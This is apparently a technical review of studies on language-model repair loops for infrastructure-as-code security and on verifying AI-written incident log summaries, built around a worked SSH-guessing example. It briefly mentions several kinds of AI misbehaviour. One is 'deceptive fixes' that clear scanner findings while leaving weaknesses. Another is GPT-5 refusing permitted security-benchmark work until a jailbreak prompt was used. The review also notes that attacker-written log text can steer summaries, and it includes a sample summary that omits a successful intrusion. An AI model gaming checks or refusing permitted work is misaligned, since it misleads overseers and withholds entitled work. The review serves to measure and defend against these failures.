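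In *TerraProbe*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fixed the intended fault in all 23 small test modules, but 10 of the repaired modules had at least one new finding. New findings don't always mean the code got worse, since a repair that adds a log bucket, for example, can introduce findings about that bucket.

*TerraProbe* also reports that 57% to 71% of the repairs it could compare in real modules were "deceptive fixes", which clear a finding but leave the weakness in place. Those rates are unreliable. Nine of the ten cases for Gemini involve Checkov's rule `CKV2_AWS_11`, which *TerraProbe* treats as a test for wildcard permissions but *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* lists as a test for network flow logs.

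### Two ways to count a security regression

A security regression is a check that passed before a repair and fails after it. In August 2026, Agyekum and Santos published the largest study of security regressions in infrastructure code. They ran the 458 IaC-Eval requests through a repair loop with different models, prompts and temperatures. Each run produced a timeline of the first version of the code and up to five repairs. They tracked 30 Checkov rules across 5,968 timelines.

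One rule can apply to several resources, which makes regressions hard to count. Suppose a file has two encrypted buckets and a repair leaves one unencrypted, so the encryption rule now passes for one bucket and fails for the other. The standard count includes this as a regression because the rule passed for at least one bucket before the repair and fails for at least one now. The strict count excludes it because it only includes cases where the rule passed for every bucket before and fails for every bucket now.

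The first row below is Agyekum and Santos's example. The other rows follow from their definitions.

| Before the repair | After the repair | Standard count | Strict count | Did a bucket lose encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both encrypted | One encrypted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both encrypted | Neither encrypted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One encrypted | The same one encrypted | Yes | No | No |
| One encrypted | Neither encrypted | Yes | No | Yes |

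823 timelines (13.8%) had at least one regression under the standard count, and 194 (3.3%) did under the strict count. The rates by repair step were 24.8% and 5.2%, respectively.

The true rate is probably somewhere between the strict and standard figures. Agyekum and Santos regard the strict figure as the defensible one and attribute most of the gap to measurement artefacts, though they advise teams to act on the standard count in production. Their explanation of the gap is too generous to the models. The third row of the table is an artefact, since nothing changed, but the first and fourth rows are real losses that the strict count leaves out. The published counts don't show how many of the other 629 timelines are of each kind.

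Both percentages also include timelines in which nobody could have observed a regression. Detecting one requires two consecutive versions that Checkov can read, and the study has only 4,440 such pairs, so at least 1,528 timelines had none. Without those timelines, the rates would be at least 18.5% and 4.4%.

The choice of count also changes which controls appear to regress most. Access control made up 38.5% of regressions under the standard count but only 9.2% under the strict one, where networking (42.6%) and encryption (21.6%) had the largest shares. Requests that involve roles usually produce several related resources, so the same rule often passes for some and fails for others.

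### Why repairs undo earlier work

Of the repair steps with a regression, Agyekum and Santos attribute 79.0% to restructured resources, or 68.4% under the strict count. In these steps, the model added, removed or renamed resource blocks while fixing an error, and lost settings from the previous version.

A program assigned these causes, and nobody checked its labels by hand. The program tested for restructuring first, so a step that both restructured the file and deleted an encryption setting counted as restructuring. It also examined only the steps with a regression, so the study doesn't show how often harmless repairs restructured the file too. The size of the edits is better evidence. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps.

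The loop later reversed 967 (36.6%) of the 2,639 regressions in the standard count, usually at the next repair. The rest remained when the timeline ended. A single regression is therefore a good reason to reject that version, but not to stop the loop.

Agyekum and Santos also report that at least one check switched back and forth in 28.5% of timelines. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.8% figure, because any such switch includes a pass followed by a failure. Unreadable versions may explain some of the difference, since a regression counts only between consecutive versions.

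The usual repair loop reports only failed checks, so the model gets no information about which working settings it needs to preserve. Agyekum and Santos suggest telling the model when a check has stopped passing, or locking the parts that already pass, but they haven't tested either idea.

### Best-so-far scores

Earlier studies of repair loops mostly reported the best result up to each round. If $s_j$ is the share of checks that version $j$ passes, the best-so-far score after round $k$ is

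$$b_k = \max(s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_k)$$

The best-so-far score can never fall. If three versions pass 70%, 85% and 78% of the checks, their best-so-far scores are 70%, 85% and 85%, but a team that deploys the last version gets one that passes 78%. The best-so-far score is fair only if the pipeline saves every version and goes back to the best one.

A revised version can pass more checks overall and still be less secure. For example, it might pass three more checks for event notifications but fail the one for open SSH access, which the earlier version passed.

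The actual scores in the study rose from an average of 73.2% for the first version to 83.1% after the third repair and 83.4% after the fourth, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third repair. But a timeline ends when its code passes every check, so the later averages come from fewer and probably harder requests. The number of timelines with results fell from 1,878 after the third repair to 1,029 after the fifth. The small drop in the average after the fifth repair could reflect this change rather than the repair making the code worse.

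### Old models and incomplete records

The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, and data collection began in December 2024. Newer models may rewrite less of the file. Each setup ran once, and some timelines may combine versions from separate runs, which could make regressions appear that no repair caused.

The records include the model's name only for runs whose prompts included retrieved security documentation. In those runs, Mistral had regressions in 33% to 41% of timelines under the standard count, and Gemini in 2% to 5%. Neither had any under the strict count. For the other runs, Agyekum and Santos could identify the model in only 36% of timelines, about two-thirds of which came from Gemini. Chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason step by step, had the lowest regression rate in this group. They also had the largest known share of Gemini runs, so the low rate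 may be due entirely to the model.

Higher figures come from work on ordinary programs. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds with GPT-4o. They repeatedly asked the model to make ten secure C and Java samples faster, add features to them, improve their security or simply make them better. The model received no scanner findings, so the experiment shows more about the risk of unchecked rewriting than about repair loops. The samples were also secure at the start, so they could only stay secure or get worse. Requests for better security led to the fewest vulnerabilities, 38 of 387.

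### Code that deploys but isn't secure

Feedback works well for fixing deployment errors. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* presents DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 CloudFormation tasks, and IaCGen, a repair loop. IaCGen checks each file's format, then whether it follows CloudFormation rules, then whether it deploys in a real AWS test account. When a stage fails, IaCGen first sends the model only the name of that stage, then the full error message if that doesn't help.

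The six models deployed between 20.8% and 30.2% of the tasks on the first attempt. Later results depended on who gave the feedback.

| Stage | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 24.6% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Up to 15 attempts, automatic feedback | 74.8% | 55.2% | 95.5% |
| Up to 25 attempts, with human feedback | Every model above 90% | Above 90% | 98.0% |

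The figure of more than 90% for every model therefore includes help from a cloud engineer, who could see the correct solution while writing instructions. One instruction gave the exact address range to add to a network. A team without a correct solution should expect results closer to the automatic ones.

Giving Claude 3.5 the full conversation also reduced the average number of attempts it needed from 5.41 to 4.55. When it received only the latest file and error, it often brought back mistakes it had already corrected.

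Successful deployment is weak evidence that a file meets the request. For 51 of the tasks, an expert listed the necessary resources and settings. On average, 58.8% of the final files had all the resources, 40.5% had all the settings and 25.2% had both. The loop may have encouraged some mismatches. The most common error was a missing value, often the identifier of a network that the model expected to exist already. In an empty test account, the file deploys if the model creates a new network, but a real user may have wanted to use an existing one.

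The paper reports security compliance in three ways. The models passed 75.3% of individual checks on average, which is the basis for the paper's claim that over 70% meet security policies. 8.4% of files passed every check, since one failed check fails the whole file, as with the clean-file rates earlier. The rate rises to 20.2% if files for which Checkov had no relevant rule also count as compliant.

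These figures show that a repair loop can make code deployable and still leave most of it with at least one security finding. They don't measure how well the models repair security faults, because IaCGen never sent the models the Checkov findings.

### One revision with scanner findings

After the validation and scans described earlier, *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* gave each model the Checkov and Trivy output for its own files and had it revise them once. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Each cell gives the figure before and after the revision.

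| Model | Valid files | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 410, 346 | 35, 72 | 233 (56.8%), 172 (49.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401, 341 | 2, 34 | 172 (42.9%), 133 (39.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 435, 355 | 2, 10 | 77 (17.7%), 218 (61.4%) |
| WizardCoder 33B | 397, 171 | 0, 0 | 2 (0.5%), 72 (42.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 249, 53 | 0, 0 | 8 (3.2%), 3 (5.7%) |
| CodeLlama 13B | 132, 52 | 4, 2 | 5 (3.8%), 14 (26.9%) |
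| Magicoder 7B | 108, 38 | 0, 1 | 1 (0.9%), 5 (13.2%) |

GPT-5.4 clearly benefited, with nearly three times as many files passing Trivy. Vargas and colleagues argue that Trivy's findings are easier for models to act on because the findings are more specific, while Checkov's often require design changes. The different pass marks probably matter too.

Claude's and Gemini's Trivy pass rates before and after revision cover different sets of files, so the apparent drop doesn't necessarily mean their code got worse. Vargas and colleagues explain that files with no findings from either scanner didn't need a revision, so the second percentage leaves them out. If six of ten files pass Trivy and two of those six also pass Checkov, leaving out those two lowers the Trivy pass rate from 60% to 50% (four of eight) before the model has changed anything.

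This explains only part of the fall. Claude's second total has 64 fewer files, but at most 35 of its files can have passed both scanners, because only 35 passed Checkov. Without those 35, the starting rate would be 52.8% instead of 56.8%, still above the 49.7% after revision. Gemini's second total has 60 fewer files, and at most two of those had passed both scanners.

Most of the other missing files probably became invalid, because the second total counts only valid ones. WizardCoder went from 397 valid files to 171, although none had passed Checkov and all should have qualified for revision. Vargas and colleagues give two different rules for which files they revised, so this can't be confirmed from the published figures. If the revisions did break these files, the percentages don't reflect it. Qwen's pass rate on Trivy, for example, rose from 3.2% to 5.7% while the number of files that passed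 fell from eight to three.

### A procedure for repair loops

The safest design treats each repair as a new piece of code and saves every version.

1. Run every check on every version. This includes validation, the plan, the whole set of scanner rules and any intent tests. A scan for the original finding alone would miss the damage described above.

2. Compare the results resource by resource. With each version in its own directory, these commands list every check that passed for a resource before the repair and no longer does:

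```
for v in before after; do
  checkov -d $v --framework terraform --soft-fail -o json > $v.json
  jq -r '.results.passed_checks[] | "\(.check_id) \(.resource)"' \
    $v.json | sort -u > $v.txt
done
comm -23 before.txt after.txt
```

If the second of two buckets loses its encryption, its name appears in the list next to the encryption rule. A deleted or renamed resource also appears, because its old name no longer passes any rule. New resources don't appear, so their findings have to come from the full scan.

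3. Limit the number of rounds. Three attempts in total is a reasonable start for security findings, since most of the evidence for repair loops with recent models comes from two retries or fewer. Shukla and colleagues also advise against more than three rounds without human review. Deployment errors can justify more, because IaCGen's average success rate rose from 51.6% after five attempts to 70.7% after ten. Each new request should include the earlier attempts and any checks that have stopped passing.

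4. Keep the best version that passes, even if it isn't the latest. A version qualifies if it is valid, meets the request, has no blocking findings and hasn't lost a check that matters. Among those, the one with the fewest serious findings is usually the best choice, and a smaller edit can break a tie. If no version qualifies, the pipeline should leave the original code in place and pass the problem to a person.

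5. Review the difference between the original and the chosen version. Comparing only the last two versions can hide a change from an earlier round. The reviewer should look for deleted resources, new skip comments and edits that have nothing to do with the finding. In Chauhan's example, the reviewer would see that the public address had changed and that the disk still had no encryption setting.

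## Checking a log summary against the log

Flow records can't show whether a password guess worked, so AWS tells analysts to check the server's own login log. The invented extract below combines login entries for server 172.31.16.21 with the server's other events and the firewall changes from CloudTrail.

| ID | Time (UTC) | Event | Account | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 14:02:10 | Login with key | backup | 10.0.4.8 | Success |
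| e2 | 14:13:05 | Login with password | admin | 203.0.113.12 | Failure |
| e3 | 14:13:09 | Login with password | admin | 203.0.113.12 | Failure |
| e4 | 14:13:14 | Login with password | deploy | 203.0.113.12 | Failure |
| e5 | 14:13:20 | Login with password | deploy | 203.0.113.12 | Failure |
| e6 | 14:13:41 | Login with password | deploy | 203.0.113.12 | Success |
| e7 | 14:14:00 | Start of log rotation | root | local | Success |
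| e8 | 14:14:02 | Restart of web service | root | local | Success |
| e9 | 14:16:30 | Removal of rule: port 22 from 0.0.0.0/0 | maria | 198.51.100.23 | Success |
| e10 | 14:16:48 | New rule: port 22 from 198.51.100.0/24 | maria | 198.51.100.23 | Success |
| e11 | 14:20:10 | Login with key | maria | 198.51.100.23 | Success |
| e12 | 14:25:00 | Health check | monitor | 10.0.4.9 | Success |

A model might summarise it like this:

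> At 14:13 UTC, 203.0.113.12 began guessing SSH passwords on server 172.31.16.21. It made six failed attempts on the accounts admin and deploy. The attack caused the web service to restart at 14:14. At 14:16, maria closed port 22 to the internet and reopened it for the office network. She logged in from the office at 14:20. Severity: low. Recommended action: none.

An analyst in a hurry would probably close the alert. Some of the details are wrong, though, and so is the verdict.

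### How summaries go wrong

Each example in this table would be an error in a summary of the log above.

| Error | Example | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "The attacker copied the customer database." | Nothing about a database |
| Omission | The summary mentions the rule that maria removed but not the one she added. | Both changes, e9 and e10 |
| Wrong actor or host | "Server 172.31.16.21 guessed passwords on 203.0.113.12." | The same two machines with the roles reversed |
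| Wrong order | "The guessing began after maria closed port 22." | Guesses more than three minutes before the change |
| Wrong count | "Six failed attempts." | Four |
| Cause asserted from coincidence | "The attack caused the web service to restart." | A restart 42 seconds after the last failed guess, with no event that connects them |
| Severity the events do not bear | "Critical: the attacker controls the whole cloud account." | Guesses against one server |

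Causes are harder to check than counts or times. The log rotation at 14:14:00 is more likely than the attack to have caused the restart, because rotation scripts often restart the service whose logs they move, but the log doesn't prove this explanation either. A careful summary would give the two times without asserting a cause.

### From the summary to the log

The checker first splits the summary into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own. Sentences are too large a unit because one sentence can combine supported and unsupported claims. The third sentence of the example contains a true claim, that the web service restarted at 14:14, and an unsupported claim about the cause.

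*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) proposes labels for checking summaries. One is for sentences without factual content, such as an offer of more information. Another is for sentences that are right under one reading and wrong under another. "The attack lasted 15 seconds" would be ambiguous here because it is true of the failed guesses but not of everything the attacker did. Rewriting such a sentence is safer than passing it.

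The next step ties each claim to event identifiers.

| Claim | Events | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.12 began guessing passwords at 14:13 | e2 | Yes |
| It made six failed attempts | e2 to e5 | No, there were four |
| The attempts were on admin and deploy | e2 to e5 | Yes |
| The web service restarted at 14:14 | e8 | Yes |
| The attack caused the restart | None | No |
| maria closed port 22 to the internet at 14:16 | e9 | Yes |
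| She reopened it for the office network | e10 | Yes |
| She logged in from the office at 14:20 | e11 | Yes |

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%$$

The severity and the recommended action depend on the whole log, so they are left out of the eight claims and checked at the end.

Having the model attach event identifiers to its claims as it writes the summary saves time, because a program can then reject any identifier that doesn't exist. The program also needs to compare each claim with the fields of the cited event, since a model can attach a real identifier to a false claim. Telling the model to use only the evidence it receives isn't enough. *Log-Insight* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing faults from logs, reports that models still fall back on what they learned in training when the evidence is ambiguous.

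Counts and times should come from a query instead of from reading. If the login events are in a database table called `logins`, this one is enough for the example:

```
SELECT source,
  COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE result = 'Failure') AS failed,
  COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE result = 'Success') AS succeeded,
  MIN(time) AS first_seen, MAX(time) AS last_seen
FROM logins
GROUP BY source;
```

It returns one row per address:

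```
10.0.4.8        0   1   14:02:10   14:02:10
198.51.100.23   0   1   14:20:10   14:20:10
203.0.113.12    4   1   14:13:05   14:13:41
```

The order of events from different systems needs extra care because the systems' clocks may differ. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that the documented attack times for a large public collection of system logs often differed by seconds from the times in the logs. A claim that depends on a two-second gap between two machines is therefore weak.

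Outsiders can write some of the text in logs, and that text may influence a model's summary. A reviewer can guard against this by checking the summary's claims against structured fields that the logging system fills in itself, such as the time, source address and result, rather than against free text in the same entry.

### From the log to the summary

The last row of the query result shows four failed logins from 203.0.113.12, not six as in the summary, and a successful login. A checker who ran the query only to test the count could easily overlook the successful login, because the summary contains no claim about successful logins from that address.

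To find omissions, the checker has to start from the log. The first task is to list the events that matter to the verdict, preferably before reading the summary. Here there are five, if repeated failures against one account count as a single event:

- failed guesses against admin (e2, e3)
- failed guesses against deploy (e4, e5)
- a successful login to deploy from the same address (e6)
- the removal of the open firewall rule (e9)
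- the new rule for the office network (e10)

The summary covers every one except e6.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{important events in the summary}}{\text{all important events}} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

That event reverses the verdict, and the correct severity is high. Unless a colleague recognises the address, the analyst has to assume that someone guessed the password for `deploy` and had access to the server. Closing port 22 at 14:16:30 was sensible, but the intruder had already been in for nearly three minutes and could have installed another way to get back in.

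Correcting the two unsupported claims would raise support to 100%, but the verdict would still be wrong. The coverage figure is also a weak warning. If each failed guess counted as a separate event, coverage would be 6 of 7, or 86%, with the same login missing. A check should therefore list the missing events as well as give a percentage.

A real incident can produce millions of log entries, and nobody can read them all. Random samples don't help much, because a sample of 1,000 entries from a million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any particular login. It is better to keep a list of questions for each type of alert and answer them by query every time. For password guessing, the list might include:

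- Did any login from the guessing address succeed?
- Did any of the targeted accounts log in from an unfamiliar address afterwards?
- Did anyone add an account, a key or a permission?
- Did anyone change the firewall rules?
- Does the log have gaps for the period?

These queries have to run on the original log. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models, describes the usual design of a summariser. A program organises the raw log by time, component or severity, the system selects the lines that look most relevant, and the model writes the summary from those lines. If the selection step drops e6, the summary can match every selected line and still miss the login.

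Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no text to inspect, a difficulty that researchers who study summaries in other fields also face. Their method changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary alone and measures how much the summary's likelihood under a model falls. The drop should be noticeable if the summary covers the fact. In the example, changing the account in e6 should make almost no difference, which would reveal the omission. They call the approach promising, but someone still has to choose which fact to change.

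Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) address that choice for hospital records in *OmitEHR*. They trained a model to predict which sentences a clinician would include, using summaries that clinicians had written before language models were common. The tool then lists the important sentences missing from a new summary, for $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. A SOC with several years of tickets written by its own analysts could try something similar, although the tool would also learn to overlook whatever those analysts tended to miss.

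A team that buys or borrows an automatic checker should find out whether it looks for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a clinical-note checker that was in production use. Under those instructions, the model was not to flag information from the conversation that was missing from the note.

### Tests that ask questions

Most studies of models in security investigations test question answering, which is easier than writing a summary. A question such as "Did any login from 203.0.113.12 succeed?" directs the model to e6, but a model writing a summary has to work out for itself that this question matters.

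*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABENCH, the broadest of these tests, which is built from public training exercises for junior analysts. It has 25 investigations with 229 questions and a separate set of 135 alerts to triage. The researchers reworded the questions to reveal less about the answers. For instance, where the original wording assumed a port scan, they first asked whether there was any evidence of one.

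Each of the eleven models worked as an agent that could run forensic tools on the files, read the output and decide what to try next. The table shows the four best models, with the average share of questions each answered correctly per investigation. The figures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet by task type are calculated from the published results by difficulty.

| Model | Memory (7 cases) | Malware (6) | Network traffic (8) | Phishing and log files (4) | All 25 | Every question correct |
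|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 74.4% | 88.5% | 84.5% | 81.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0% | 68.9% | 68.6% | 80.7% | 71.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 58.9% | 50.6% | 72.6% | 57.9% | 3 |

The last column is more relevant to summaries because a summary combines many answers into one account, and a single wrong answer can change the verdict, as e6 does. Even the best model got every answer right in only 8 of 25 investigations.

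Scores also depended on what the attacker had done. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered all the questions about reconnaissance, such as port scans, but 74% of those about attempts to avoid detection. Only two of the 19 task classes concern plain log files, so the results are better evidence about investigation in general than about logs.

The failure analysis by Jajodia and colleagues is more useful than their ranking because it records whether a model gave up, ran out of turns or gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o failed on 45.4% of the questions and GPT-5 on 19.3%, mostly because GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and GPT-5 on 0.44%. Wrong answers fell only from 19.2% to 14.9%. An analyst can see when a model has given up, but a wrong answer looks like a right one. Wrong answers fell more between the older and newer Claude models, from 23.6% to 11.5%.

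Most of the models, including the two best, failed most often because an early mistake kept them from answering later questions correctly. A model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, for example, can't answer any questions about that PDF. Shallow investigation was another common cause. Asked to find the machine behind a port scan, weaker models chose the address with the most packets, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of ports that a scan produces. In a summary, that mistake would identify the wrong machine as the attacker.

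All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and today's should do better. The scores could also be too high for two other reasons. First, solutions to the exercises are available online, so the models may have learned some of them in training. On seven newer exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60.3% of the questions and GPT-4o 36.8%, well below their benchmark averages. Jajodia and colleagues take the unchanged ranking as a sign that memorisation hardly mattered, but it could raise both scores without changing the order. The newer exercises may also be harder. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions on a different set. Second, GPT-5 needed a jailbreak prompt to get through the benchmark without refusing on policy grounds, so a team that uses it normally may get fewer answers.

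The agent had a built-in summariser that condensed long tool output before the model continued. GPT-5 offers the fairest comparison because it never ran out of room for its input. With the summariser, its score rose from 64.9% to 76.3% on memory tasks and from 82.1% to 88.4% on network tasks, but fell by about a point elsewhere. Jajodia and colleagues conclude that the summaries kept the important details. The scores don't quite establish that, because an agent can answer more questions overall and still miss a few for lack of details. The summariser was also given the question each time, which a summariser in a SOC usually isn't.

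In the triage test, four models received an alert with the matching network traffic and decided whether the alert was genuine. These totals combine the two data sets.

| Model | Real attacks recognised (of 55) | False alarms recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 raised no false alarms in 80 cases, but with so few cases, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.7% (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, a SOC with 1,000 alerts, 10 of them real, would have about 36 false escalations alongside the real ones. In the test, 41% of the alerts were real attacks, a much higher share than most teams see.

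### Searching logs for attacks

Anand and colleagues' benchmark, AuditBench, is closer to everyday log work. It consists of operating-system logs from 51 scenarios, 25 recorded in the researchers' own lab and 26 taken from a public collection. For one task, the model had to decide whether an alert was a real attack. For the other three, it had to find every instance of a particular activity:

- lateral movement, when an attacker gets from one machine to another
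- persistence, when an attacker sets up a way to return
- exfiltration, when an attacker takes data out

The table adds up the results for both sets of scenarios. Each cell gives the number of attacks found, then the number of false alarms.

| Task | Attacks | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | 10 | 10, 15 | 7, 12 | 10, 134 | 10, 133 | 10, 24 |
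| Lateral movement | 24 | 2, 3 | 5, 12 | 11, 45 | 12, 41 | 5, 19 |
| Persistence | 9 | 5, 3 | 7, 8 | 8, 42 | 7, 25 | 4, 18 |
| Exfiltration | 7 | 7, 3 | 5, 4 | 7, 37 | 7, 18 | 3, 5 |

The published false-positive rates make the results on the last three tasks look better than they are, because Anand and colleagues divide the number of false alarms by the number of log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for exfiltration is about 0.05%, but 37 of the 44 cases it reported (84%) were false alarms.

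The perfect triage scores also need care. Long logs went to the models in chunks, and an attack counted as found if the model flagged any chunk of that scenario. Both Gemini models flagged about 80% of the harmless chunks. At that rate, a model that flagged chunks at random would catch a four-chunk attack 99.8% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^4 = 0.998$$

GPT-5 had the opposite problem with lateral movement. It raised 3 false alarms but found only 2 of the 24 movements. A summary based on its output would contain few false events but leave out most of what the attacker did.

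Splitting a log into chunks can cause omissions. In the lab scenarios, the number of exfiltration cases found varied with chunk size, although Anand and colleagues describe performance as fairly stable across sizes. Both Gemini models found all five cases with 400-line chunks, two with 200-line chunks, and two or three with larger chunks. Five cases are too few to recommend a size, but they suggest that a team should test its own. In the example log, a boundary between e5 and e6 would leave the successful login in a chunk with no failed guesses, where it would look routine.

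Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had in common. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on names. In one case, GPT-5 inferred from a scheduled task called `clear_logs` and a file called `DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat` that someone was deleting security records. The data set's publishers had labelled the activity as harmless. In a claim-by-claim check, an event showing that a program ran supports only the claim that it ran, and a claim that the program deleted something needs a deletion event.

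Anand and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, rate all the models' explanations, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. They report averages between 3.79 and 4.64 for the four tasks. The scores cover only attacks that the models correctly found, so they leave out missed attacks and false alarms. GPT-5's explanations of lateral movement averaged 5.00, but that average covers at most 2 of the 24 movements.

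### Extracting facts from threat reports

Threat intelligence is written information about attackers and their methods. Extracting facts from it is like summarising a log, except that the input is already prose. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract four kinds of facts from 350 full reports averaging 3,009 words. The ranges cover the three models, tested without examples or extra training.

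| Fact | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the hacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack methods | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

About three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues think this is because real reports also mention other groups and older attacks, which the models confuse with the main subject. They note that earlier studies found precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but on texts of roughly 20 to 100 words. Logs have even more irrelevant material around the important events, so a test on short, tidy extracts will probably overstate a summariser's accuracy.

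GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on vulnerabilities was 28 percentage points. The researchers could not measure the other models' confidence.

Mezzi and colleagues also conclude that extra training on example reports doesn't reliably help, but this is less certain. The training raised Gemini's precision on attack methods from 0.68 to 0.89, and the published results after training are identical for GPT-4o and Mistral on all four kinds of facts, which suggests a copying error.

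### Tests of the reports themselves

Few studies measure security summaries directly. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) examines incident summaries. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) cites it as finding that summaries written by a model alone often omit key details and introduce factual errors.

Phan and colleagues' own study is the closest to the check described above. Their method, DeepFaith, writes incident reports from the output of an automated defence system. It splits each report into claims, calculates the share that the evidence supports, and rewrites the report if that share is below 0.8. The researchers simulated attacks on a test network and compared DeepFaith with three other methods, using LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. They also sorted the errors in 200 reports by type.

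| Method | Supported claims | Invented events |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% |
| Model with a plain prompt | 68% | 21.4% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 75% | 15.8% |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% |

Templates rarely invented events, but they missed critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%, which is a reason to measure omissions separately from inventions. A template copies its facts directly from the evidence, so it is strange that 28% of its claims had no support when only 5.2% counted as invented. Different ways of counting may explain this.

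DeepFaith scored 92% partly because it uses the study's own measure to decide which reports to reject. Without the rejection step it scored 86%, still far above the other methods, so most of the gain seems to come from giving the model well-organised evidence and telling it to stay within that evidence.

Phan and colleagues used the defence system's own account of the attack as evidence, not the raw log. In their worked case, the system estimated a 78% probability that the attacker was moving between machines. A report of such movement would count as supported even if that estimate was wrong.

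A summary can also meet a threshold for supported claims despite omissions. The SSH summary at the start of this section would fail DeepFaith's test with 75% support. If the model corrected the count from six to four, support would rise to 87.5% and the summary would pass, even though it would still omit the successful login and rate the severity as low.

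## Measuring drift in automated log analysis

Checking a summary against its log shows whether that one summary is right. The same system may give a different verdict if it runs again, if the log is longer, or if the provider has replaced the model.

### Facts that disappear along a chain

Many logs are longer than the amount of text a model can read at once. In the benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-4o without a summariser reached this limit in 11 of the 25 investigations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. Their summariser splits long tool output into segments. The model summarises the first segment, then uses that summary and the second segment to write a new summary, and repeats this until the last segment.

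Agents also condense their own history. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), coding agents such as Codex send the whole conversation back to the model to be summarised when the conversation nears the context limit. Codex then warns the user that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. An agent that works on an incident for hours may compact its history several times before anyone writes the shift report or the weekly report.

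If each step keeps a fact with probability $r$, and the steps are independent, the chance that the fact survives $k$ steps is

$$S_k = r^k, \qquad 0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

A summariser that keeps 97% of the facts at each step therefore loses about a quarter of them over ten steps.

In a segment-by-segment summary, the model rewrites facts from early in the log more often than later ones. With ten segments, it rewrites a fact from the first segment ten times and a fact from the last segment once. The average survival rate is then 85%, but the rate for facts from the first segment, which may include how the intruder got in, is 74%.

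Some facts are also lost more easily than others. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression discards exact values, edge cases and exceptions first and keeps the general pattern. In the SSH log from the previous section, the successful login to `deploy` is such an exception, a single success after four failures. Suppose half the facts always survive and each of the others has a 94% chance of surviving each step. The first step still keeps 97% of all facts on average, but after ten steps only 54% of the more fragile half remain.

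*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) measured the loss of facts during summarisation, using collections of documents about events rather than logs. Methods that summarised in stages generally did worse than giving the model the full text. The best intermediate summaries contained significantly more of the reference facts than the final ones, so the models had found facts that they later dropped. When the models merged summaries level by level, the text became steadily more abstract and often lost names and numbers. Differences in length may explain part of the gap, since a longer summary has room for more facts.

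*ConCise* (2026) explains why rewriting is the weak point by comparing a summary that the model rewrites every round with a list of conclusions to which it only adds. A rewritten summary can't regain a dropped fact unless the fact turns up again in new evidence, while conclusions on the list stay unchanged. The proof assumes that later rounds never find the same facts again, which is too pessimistic for many logs, because an intruder who keeps using an account leaves new evidence each time. The list also grows with every round and retains any wrong conclusions.

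*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary also affects what the system looks up for the next. If the system keeps the raw text and can go back to it, the error should stay roughly flat. According to the paper, common benchmarks for model memory don't measure how errors build up over many rounds.

A team can measure the loss on its own system with a stored log. Someone picks 40 facts from the beginning, middle and end of the log, runs the whole chain, saves every intermediate summary and marks where each fact disappears. If 30 facts survive four steps, the average retention per step is

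$$\left(\frac{30}{40}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.93$$

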